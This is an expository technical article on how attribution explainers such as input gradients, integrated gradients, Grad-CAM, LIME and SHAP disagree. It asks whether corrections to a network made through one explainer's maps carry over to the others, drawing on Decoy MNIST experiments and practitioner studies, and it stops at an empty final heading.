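# Disagreement between explanation methods, and whether a human correction made through one carries over to others

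## Attribution maps and how people correct a network through them

An attribution map scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it mattered to one prediction of a neural network. A method that produces such maps is called an explainer. Engineers use the maps to find predictions that rest on the wrong part of the input, and since at least 2017 they have also used them to correct the network. A person marks the parts that the map should not highlight, and further training lowers the scores of those parts. This training usually uses a single explainer. Different explainers often highlight different parts of the same input, so a correction that fixes one explainer's map may leave the others unchanged, and it may or may not change what the network does.

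*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced Decoy MNIST, a dataset that later experiments reuse. It adds a grey square of 4×4 pixels to a random corner of every image in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random. A small network trained on Decoy MNIST classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, because it had come to rely on the square. The same network reached 96% on the test images of ordinary MNIST. A feature like the square, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a confounder. Confounders also occur in data that nobody has deliberately altered. The paper cites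 a hospital model in which asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of readmission, because the asthmatic patients in the training records had received better care.

A person can mark the square as irrelevant, and the network can then be trained with that information. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tested this on a small convolutional network, which scans images with learned filters. Without correction, the network classified 78.9% of the test images correctly. With a correction through input gradients, one of the simplest explainers, it reached 98.8%, the same as a network trained on images without squares. Input-gradient maps highlighted an average of 23.1% of the square's area before the correction and none of it afterward. LIME, an explainer that was not used in the correction, highlighted 59.8% of the square before and still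 highlighted 32.1% afterward. Someone who checked the repair only with input gradients would therefore think it was complete, even though the LIME result is a reason to keep looking for the fault.

### How the explainers compute their maps

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the common explainers into one notation. The network's score for a class is $f(x)$, the input has features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $\phi_i$ is the explainer's score for feature $i$.

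Input gradients are the derivative of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value means that a tiny change to the feature would change the output a lot. Some versions take the absolute value. Where the output is locally flat, the method can give a feature a score near zero even though a larger change to it would alter the prediction.

Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the value of the feature, so that a pixel with value zero always scores zero:

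$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$, often an all-black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. They then multiply the average by the difference between the two:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

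These scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Input gradients lack it.

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional one. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score for class $c$ over each grid, uses the average as that grid's weight, sums the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

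$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces a patch $p$ of the input with some neutral value and records the drop in the output:

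$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many perturbed copies of the input with some of its parts switched off, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the network's outputs on those copies. In an image the parts are patches of neighbouring pixels. If $z_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, and $x_z$ is the matching copy, LIME solves

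$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model form the attribution map, and $\Omega$ keeps the model simple, for instance by allowing only a few coefficients to be non-zero.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. SHAP gives feature $i$ its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

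$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The set $N$ contains all $d$ features. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features, so practical versions estimate it from samples. One of them, KernelSHAP, is a LIME regression with specific weights and no complexity penalty.

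Explanation methods can give different scores for the same function and input, even when each is computed correctly. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), input gradients, gradient times input, and occlusion with zero as the neutral value all give the scores (1, 1). Integrated gradients and SHAP with a baseline of (0, 0) give (½, ½), because they divide the output of 1 between the features. Moving the baseline for integrated gradients to (1, 0) changes its scores to (0, 1), because only the second feature now differs from the baseline.

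Influence functions, a different kind of explainer, estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, without retraining the network (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*).

The explainers also differ in which networks they can explain and how long they take. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that LIME works on any model, input gradients need a differentiable one, and Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for one LIME map and 0.000045 seconds for one input-gradient map. They timed both on a laptop and meant the figures only as a sense of scale, but the gap is a factor of more than 30,000. This matters for correction because training has to recompute the map of every marked image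 repeatedly. That favours using gradient-based explainers for training and LIME as an outside check.

Papers on correcting networks through explanations tend to use the abbreviation IG for input gradients, including both papers by Friedrich's group and the overview by Teso and colleagues. Most other papers, including the survey by Sarpong and Commey, use it for integrated gradients. A reader who confuses the two will misread the results. For example, when Friedrich and colleagues corrected the Decoy MNIST network through Grad-CAM, input-gradient maps still highlighted 11.9% of the square and integrated-gradient maps 21.0%.

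### The correction loop

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Teso and Kersting named the procedure explanatory interactive learning (XIL). They started from active learning, in which a program picks unlabelled examples for a person to label. The person is never told why the model makes its predictions, so they cannot object to its reasons. Teso and Kersting added an explanation to each example shown to the person and let them correct the explanation. A later typology by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues divides the loop into four steps, Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

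In the Select step, the program takes an example from a pool. Active learning normally selects examples on which the model is uncertain, while the experiments in the typology use random selection. The choice may matter more here than in ordinary labelling, because a network that relies on a confounder can be very confident on the images that contain it. Selecting by uncertainty could then skip the images that a person most needs to see.

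In the Explain step, the network makes a prediction, the explainer computes a map, and the person sees both. Teso and Kersting warn that the maps of a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad and draw the person's attention to the wrong things. They suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

In the Obtain step, the person does nothing if the prediction and the map are both right. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, and in Teso and Kersting's version does not have to address the map. The method is motivated by the case where the prediction is correct but the map is wrong, which they call "right for the wrong reasons". Nearly every training image in Decoy MNIST is like this. The network labels a 7 as a 7, but the map highlights the corner. Correcting labels cannot fix this, because the label is already right.

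The person usually answers with a mask, which marks the input regions that should, or should not, matter. For an image, the mask is a grid of zeros and ones of the same size. The meaning of the ones varies between papers. Ross and colleagues use them for irrelevant pixels, such as those of the grey square. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe a mask of the relevant features and penalise gradients outside it. According to the typology, people generally find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to state the right one, partly because the relevant region of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant rest.

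The Revise step trains the network on the correction, and the loop starts again until the budget of queries runs out or the model is good enough. Most methods do this by adding a term to the training objective. The typology writes the general form as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f_\theta(X), y\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(\mathrm{expl}_\theta(X), M\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $X$ for the inputs, $y$ for the labels and $M$ for the masks. The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary one and grows when the network gets labels wrong. The explanation loss $L_{\text{exp}}$ grows when the map conflicts with the mask, for instance when input gradients are large inside the square. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With a $\lambda$ far too small the correction has no effect, and with one far too large the network stops learning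 the task: Ross and colleagues saw accuracy fall to the level of random guessing.

The term $\mathrm{expl}_\theta$ in this objective is the training explainer. Training changes the weights so that this explainer's maps respect the mask. A held-out explainer is used only to check the result. Its maps can change because they depend on the same weights, but the objective does not require them to. Teso and Kersting's own method does not use the explanation loss. Instead, it adds copies of the image to the training data with the marked parts randomised and the label unchanged, so the explainer affects only what the person sees.

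Many experiments run only the last part of the loop, the Revise step. In the typology's main comparisons, every training image came with a ready-made mask and the explanation loss applied from the first round of training, so no person looked at a map and decided what was wrong with it. This is a sensible way to study whether the Revise step works, but it leaves out the part where the choice of explainer affects what a person notices.

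### Faithfulness

Ross and colleagues state that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, forcing the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. The case for correcting explanations therefore depends on faithfulness, which is how well an attribution map reflects what drives the network's output. If the explainer is unfaithful, training can improve the map and leave the network largely unchanged. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes the explainers are correct, and they call that assumption an open question after seeing explainers contradict one another on the same corrected network.

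One way to check a map is to change the input and watch the output. Ross and colleagues did this with a table that joined 4 columns of flower measurements to 30 columns of breast-cancer data. Their network averaged 92% accuracy on test data and 81% once they removed the flower columns, so it depended on them. Input gradients were large in those columns. LIME identified only one important column, from the cancer data, even when they varied how it perturbed the input, so it was the less faithful explainer on this table. Ross and colleagues suspect that the table is an unusually bad case for LIME, because LIME works best when it can switch a few meaningful chunks of the input on and off, and a table of continuous measurements has no such chunks. That is a fair defence of LIME on images and text, but it also means that an explainer found faithful on one kind of data may not be faithful on another.

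### Three questions about transfer

Early work treated the choice of explainer as a matter of convenience. Ross and colleagues found that LIME and input gradients picked out largely the same words in newsgroup posts and that both exposed the grey square in Decoy MNIST. Teso and Kersting cite that agreement and say their method can use any explainer of individual predictions. But explainers are not interchangeable, so the claim that a correction "transfers" combines three questions that need different evidence.

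A correction made through one explainer can also change the maps of held-out explainers, an effect called map transfer here. In the 2023 experiment with the grey square, map transfer was partial and varied with the explainer. Friedrich and colleagues call the percentage of the square that an explainer highlights the wrong-reason score, and lower is better. After the correction through input gradients, the score for integrated gradients fell from 41.3% to 0.0%, which is unsurprising because that method averages input gradients along a path. The score fell from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM and by a little under half for LIME.

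Behavioural transfer is a separate matter and means that the network itself has stopped relying on the confounder. Researchers can test for it by altering or removing the confounder and checking the network's outputs. Decoy MNIST randomises the squares in its test images, and the rise in accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% is good evidence that the square no longer misleads the network enough to matter for accuracy.

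A clean map does not guarantee such a result. The squares in the training images have only ten shades, one for each digit. A network's output could be flat around each shade and jump in the gaps between them. Its input gradients inside the square would then be zero on every training image, satisfying the correction, but it could still use the square to predict the digit. Integrated gradients could detect the jumps because they follow a path from the baseline through the gaps. The trained network also scored 0.0% under integrated gradients and recovered its accuracy, which suggests that it did not learn such a function. Only these additional checks provide that evidence, because the score under the training explainer would have been the same either way.

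A correction can also improve a network's behaviour without improving its attribution maps. One method that Friedrich and colleagues tested uses Grad-CAM to reward the network for highlighting the digit, but doesn't penalise it for highlighting the square. Accuracy on the Decoy MNIST test images rose to 96.6%, close to the level of a network trained without squares, but the share of the square that Grad-CAM highlighted also rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%. Anyone who judged this correction by its maps would have rejected it, although the network had largely stopped making the errors the square used to cause.

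Someone who saw a different explainer's map might not have given the same correction. Teso and Kersting define a correction as the set of parts that the explanation marked as relevant and that the person believes to be irrelevant, so it can never include a part that the map leaves blank, however heavily the network relies on that part. With the joined table of flowers and cancer data, a person who saw input gradients would have had good reason to strike out the flower columns, whereas a person who saw LIME's explanation would have had nothing to strike out. The same can happen with the grey square in Decoy MNIST. In the typology's sample image, the Grad-CAM map of the uncorrected network shows no activation on the square, although the scores over the whole test set leave little doubt that the network relied on it. A person who saw only that map would have accepted the prediction, and there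 would have been no correction to transfer. Experiments with ready-made masks cannot detect this kind of failure, because the mask covers the square whatever the map shows.

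## How often explainers disagree: the 2022 study with practitioners

The choice of explainer would hardly matter to a person correcting a network if explainers nearly always highlighted the same features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how much explainers disagree. They interviewed people who use explainers at work, turned the answers into six measures of agreement, and applied the measures to six explainers on tables, text and images.

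### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees were data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

The practitioners wanted different explainers to support the same conclusions, but they did not expect the scores themselves to match. All but one said that the numbers from different explainers are not directly comparable. For 21 of them, the most important information was the set of top features, usually the top five to ten. The sign of a feature's score, which shows whether the feature counted for or against the prediction, mattered to 19, and the order of the top features mattered to 18. Sixteen compared particular features, for example to see whether salary outranked credit score in a loan decision. One interviewee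 had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

### Six measures of agreement

Let $T_a(k)$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $a$, ignoring signs, and let $r_a(s)$ be the rank of feature $s$. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it also has the same rank in both:

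$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a(k)\cap T_b(k)|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a(k)\cap T_b(k) : r_a(s)=r_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same rank, and signed rank agreement requires both.

The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a set of $n$ features, which the user can choose. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it is

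$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_s \bigl(r_a(s)-r_b(s)\bigr)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose two explainers score the five features behind one loan decision:

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.50 | +0.40 |
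| Debt | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Savings | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Age | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Years in job | +0.10 | +0.10 |

With $k = 3$, both explanations have income, debt and savings as their top three features, so feature agreement is 1. Only savings has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is ⅓. Income and debt keep their signs, so sign agreement is ⅔. Signed rank agreement is 0, because savings changes sign and the other two change rank. Over all five features, income and debt each move by one place, and the rank correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Pairwise rank agreement is also 0.9, since nine of the ten pairs keep their order. Depending on the metric, someone could truthfully report that these two explanations agree fully or not at all.

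In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features across the dataset. Their rankings of those eight were only weakly related (a Kendall's τ of 0.43, which could be chance with so few features). LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Feature agreement is the most relevant of the six measures for correcting a network. A person who marks a confounder needs to see it highlighted, but whether it ranks second or fourth makes little difference. The stricter measures therefore make disagreement look like a bigger problem for correction than it is, though they matter to a loan officer who has to give an applicant the main reason for a decision.

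### Which explainers agreed

For tabular data, Krishna and colleagues used two datasets. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial program had labelled as high or low risk for reoffending. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees on each dataset. For text, they trained an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, to sort news sentences by topic. For images, they explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an existing convolutional network, on 1,449 photographs.

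The explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP, input gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to account for most of the disagreement.

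On tabular data, input gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. Only the second pair multiplies the gradient by the feature's value or by its distance from a baseline. On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants.

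On COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but chance explains part of the difference. The comparison used the top five of seven features, and any two sets of five share at least three. Unrelated rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, compared with 0.14 on rank agreement.

Explainers disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and even more on text. For the news sentences, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, so on average two explainers put the same word in about one of the 11 positions at most. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 for input gradients and gradient times input. That pair had disagreed strongly on the tabular data, so agreement on one kind of data does not reliably predict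 agreement on another. LIME's rank correlation with the other explainers was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. This is partly due to chance, because unrelated rankings match on average in one position out of seven on COMPAS but only one out of twenty on German Credit. They also suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, since a complicated function is harder to summarise with one score per feature. The evidence for this is weak. Disagreement was similar or stronger on the neural networks compared with logistic regression, but there was only one such comparison on each of two tabular datasets. The tree ensembles add little evidence because they have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them.

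On images, agreement was very high for some pairs of explainers and very low for others. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, using outlines that came with the dataset. Their rank correlation was 0.90, their feature agreement 0.95 and their signed rank agreement 0.82. The gradient-based explainers scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Other gradient-based pairs also disagreed strongly.

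The researchers took this as a sign that disagreement depends on the size of the units that receive scores. That is plausible, but they compared different explainers at each size, and LIME and KernelSHAP are similar enough that they would probably agree more than the others anyway. A rank correlation over all pixels also counts the order of thousands of unimportant pixels as much as the order of the important ones, so two maps that highlight the same small object could still score near zero.

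The study does not compare LIME with a gradient-based explainer on images, which is the comparison that matters most when engineers train a correction through gradients and check it with LIME. On the uncorrected Decoy MNIST network, LIME highlighted far more of the grey square than input gradients did.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, and in 4% that they completely agreed. According to the appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of explainers, the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. If so, typical cases would show more disagreement, but in the main text the researchers describe the examples as showing various levels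 of agreement.

When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation to rely on or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the explainer's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

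Choosing an explanation by intuition is a particular problem when the aim is to correct the model. A person who expects a network to recognise digits by their strokes may prefer the map that highlights the strokes and dismiss the one that shows the network relying on the grey square. But intuition can also help people notice a problem. One participant saw that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

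The researchers also asked participants about disagreements in their everyday work. Of the 19 who used explainers and answered, 14 had run into them. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite explainer or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used or proposed a measure of faithfulness. The study's prominent figure of 86% who chose arbitrarily or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

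Sarpong and Commey argue that not all such conflicts are evidence that something is wrong. They point out that input gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. In their view, disagreement is informative only between explainers that share settings such as the baseline and the way they perturb the input. They advise checking first that both explain the same output and score the same units. This is sound advice, but it doesn't settle which features matter. The interviewees already knew that the numbers meant different things, and they ran several explainers to answer that question. Someone who corrects a network also has to answer it before drawing a mask.

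### Changing the settings of a single explainer

One explainer can also produce conflicting maps of the same prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studies a convolutional network that finds flood water in satellite radar images. The explainer, a form of occlusion, scores each patch by how far occluding it lowers the predicted probability of water in the rest of the area the network had labelled as water. Scores are positive for patches that supported the prediction and negative for patches that worked against it.

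The patches ranged from about 8×8 to 128×128 pixels, in images of 512×512. Smaller patches received lower scores simply because altering them changed less of the image. Large patches often covered both a narrow river and its banks, so it was impossible to tell from their scores whether the river or the banks had mattered.

The choice of what to put in the patch had a more serious effect. In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers, filling each patch with the average value of the background gave water positive scores and land negative ones. Shuffling the pixels within each patch instead reversed these signs, even though the network and images were the same.

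Filling the patches with the lowest value in the image data gave mostly positive scores everywhere, with land usually scoring higher than water. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to how radar works. Water reflects little of the signal back, so a very low value resembles water. Putting that value on land both removes real evidence and adds something that looks like a flood.

To see which maps were more faithful, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions in order of their scores and measured how well the network still found the water. With the lowest-value maps, performance held up until they had deleted at least 60% of the regions, so the top-ranked regions were not the ones the network needed most. In the wide-river images, deleting the top 30% according to the average-background maps ruined the prediction. This is evidence in favour of those maps, but the test is not neutral, because it replaces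 deleted water with average background, which is almost the same operation that produced the maps. Schlegel and Hänsch also found that the result depends on how they delete regions, and they do not name one replacement as the most faithful in general.

Their study covers one network and one task. It compares the maps by eye, by the distribution of their scores and by deletion, but gives no agreement score to compare with those of Krishna and colleagues. It does show that an explainer's name is not enough to identify a map, because two maps both called "occlusion" can support opposite conclusions about the same river.

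### Transformers and large language models

Krishna and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Later measurements on transformers mostly compare two explainers on one model. *PLEX* (2025) introduces an explainer for text classifiers built on large language models and compares it with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. It then rose as the lists grew longer, which the paper presents as a converging consensus. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because two lists that contain every word in a sentence overlap completely.

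*CALM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.639 between SHAP and LIME scores over 1,000 texts and calls the explanations "method-agnostic". That seems too strong, because the correlation leaves more than half of the variation in one method's scores unexplained by the other's. Both methods also work by perturbing the input, so the result may not extend to methods that work differently.

Language models can also explain their own answers. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines such explanations for the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model scores as important with those it changes in a counterfactual, an altered input meant to reverse the answer. The two matched poorly for ChatGPT-5, even worse for Llama-3.1, and better for Claude-4.6.

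Some disagreement comes from randomness within one explainer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same inputs to a transformer for tabular data. The top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs on two datasets, but in only 70.2% on a third. Changing how the explainer sampled its background examples, which stand in for missing features, raised that figure to 80.3%. A user who compares one run of SHAP with one run of LIME on data like the third dataset cannot tell how much of the difference comes from this randomness.

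Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 explainers on eight image networks, some convolutional and some vision transformers. They measured each explainer's quality rather than the agreement between pairs. The explainers that did best on convolutional networks did not reliably do best on transformers. For instance, Grad-CAM and its variant scored well on a standard test of whether a map points to the right object, but their maps were not robust on transformers in which every part of the image can attend to every other. A practitioner's preferred explainer may therefore be a poor choice for a different type of network.

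Methods that score training examples instead of parts of the input also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found almost no correlation on language models between methods based on gradients and methods based on embeddings, the numerical representations a model assigns to text.

### Different models that make the same predictions

All of these comparisons keep the model fixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used only SHAP and varied the model. The study trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared their SHAP scores on the test cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their SHAP scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles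 and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated as high risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost, one of the tree ensembles, and age in the logistic regression.

Explanations of two different models can differ and both be correct, because the models can reach the same answer in different ways. When two explainers disagree about one network, they are describing the same function, and a person has to work out what each one measures.

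Thackshanaramana attributes the differences mainly to the type of model. In a controlled experiment on identical training data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. The seed comparison is a weaker control than it appears, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling and a new seed should reproduce the same model. The main comparison also used different versions of SHAP for XGBoost and logistic regression, which may have widened the gap.

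The choice of explainer also affects comparisons between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared pairs of models that perform about equally well and found that their top features differed in 10–12% of cases under SHAP and almost never under LIME.

Neural networks of the same type can still differ from one another. Thackshanaramana found an average correlation of only 0.552 between them and suggests that training led them to different solutions. Small changes to a trained network can have a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes ten copies of the language model DistilBERT with slight random noise added to their attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. When words were ranked by the attention they received, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.637 across the copies.

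This complicates any test of map transfer, because a correction retrains the network. If a held-out explainer's map changes afterward, the cause may be the correction or the retraining itself. Researchers can separate the two by retraining a second network in the same way but without the explanation loss, then comparing its maps with the corrected network's.

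## Why explainers give different maps of the same network

Functions with one or two features are enough to show why explainers disagree about the same network and what that means for a correction. In the examples below, $x$ is the value of a confounder, and the explanation loss is the square of the confounder's score.

### A linear model

Suppose a model's output is $f(x) = wx$, where $x$ is the confounder and $w$ is its weight. Input gradients give the score $w$ for every input. Gradient times input gives $wx$, as do integrated gradients and occlusion when both use a baseline of zero. With $w = 2$ and $x = 3$, the scores are 2 and 6. If training reduces $w$ to zero, all four methods give a score of zero for every input, so a correction made through one carries over fully to the others.

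If $x$ is 0, gradient times input is 0 whatever the weight $w$, so a person looking at the map has nothing to mark. A penalty of $(wx)^2$ doesn't change the weight either, because its derivative with respect to $w$, $2wx^2$, is also 0. A penalty on the input gradient, $w^2$, still pushes the weight toward zero. A correction through gradient times input therefore needs marked examples in which the confounder is nonzero.

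A pixel's value also affects how strongly a penalty on gradient times input acts. In Decoy MNIST, the brightness of the training squares runs from 255 for the digit 0 down to 30 for the digit 9. For a linear model that used this brightness, the penalty would be about 72 times stronger on an image of a 0 than on an image of a 9. A penalty on input gradients would be equally strong on both.

Integrated gradients also give a score of zero wherever the input equals the baseline, because their score for a linear model is $w(x - x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. With an all-black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, including those in a black border that predicts the label. Sarpong and Commey consider this baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead, but then pixels that match the new baseline score zero.

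### A function with a flat region

Now take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$, a tiny change to the input makes no difference, so the gradient is 0. Replacing the input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also give 1, because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second:

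$$(2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

A squared penalty on the gradient is 0 at this point, so it corrects nothing, while a squared penalty on integrated gradients is 1. To see whether training could reduce that penalty, add a weight $v$ that starts at 1:

$$f(x) = 1 - v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0 for every value of the weight $v$, so penalising the gradient never changes $v$. Integrated gradients equal $v$, so penalising them drives $v$ toward 0, where the output no longer depends on the confounder.

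The gradient penalty can fail on one marked example and still work over the whole training set, if other examples have values of $x$ below 1. At $x = 0.5$, the gradient is $v$, and penalising it there reduces the same weight, which also repairs the prediction at $x = 2$. The penalty is least likely to work when the confounder always has the same value, like an identical stamp on every scan from one hospital, because the gradient may then be zero on every example.

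In smooth networks, the gradient in such a region is small rather than exactly zero. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ as an example. The integrated gradients score is 0.993, which is the output's rise from the baseline $x = 0$, but the gradient is only 0.034. A penalty on the squared score is therefore nearly 900 times as large for integrated gradients as for the gradient.

That advantage depends on computing the integral accurately. Software usually approximates it from the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. If it uses only the gradient at the input, the result is gradient times input, which is 0 at $x = 2$ in the ReLU example. An engineer who uses fewer points to make training faster may therefore lose the benefit of integrated gradients.

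Integrated gradients can also miss sensitivity to an input that input gradients detect. For $f(x) = v\,|x - 1|$, the output at $x = 2$ is the same as at the baseline of 0, so integrated gradients and occlusion give 0 for every $v$, although the input gradient at $x = 2$ is $v$. A penalty on the input gradient can therefore reduce $v$ while a penalty on integrated gradients has no effect, so neither explainer is safer in general.

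### Resolution, cancellation and clipping in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM maps differ from the others partly because they are coarse. If a network reduces a 28×28 image to a 7×7 grid, each cell corresponds to a 4×4 block of pixels, the size of the grey square in Decoy MNIST. A cell's activation usually also depends on pixels outside its block. A cell next to the square can therefore respond to it, and a penalty on the masked cell alone would not apply to that response.

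Grad-CAM also adds up the feature maps, or channels, so opposite contributions can cancel. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 3 in the corner cell, with weights of 1 and −1. The sum is 0 and the map is blank there, although a change that affected only one channel would change the output. Training can clear the corner of the map in this way, by strengthening an opposing channel without removing the channel that responds to the square.

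The gradients within a single channel can also cancel out, because Grad-CAM averages them over the whole grid. If a channel has two cells and the output is $A_1 - A_2$, the gradients are 1 and −1, their average is 0, and the channel contributes nothing to the map. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient. With activations of 3 and 1, it gives scores of 3 and −1, which add up to the output of 2. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, training can also lower the score of the corner by changing how the network responds to the rest of the image.

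Finally, Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero. If the corner's sum is −3, the corner counts against the class, but the map is blank there, so a penalty on the map has no effect. With two classes, evidence against one can decide the prediction in favour of the other. A correction that uses only the map for the correct class can miss this evidence, though the map for the other class may show it. Any of these effects could explain why the Grad-CAM map of one uncorrected Decoy MNIST network was blank on the square.

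### Explainers as local approximations

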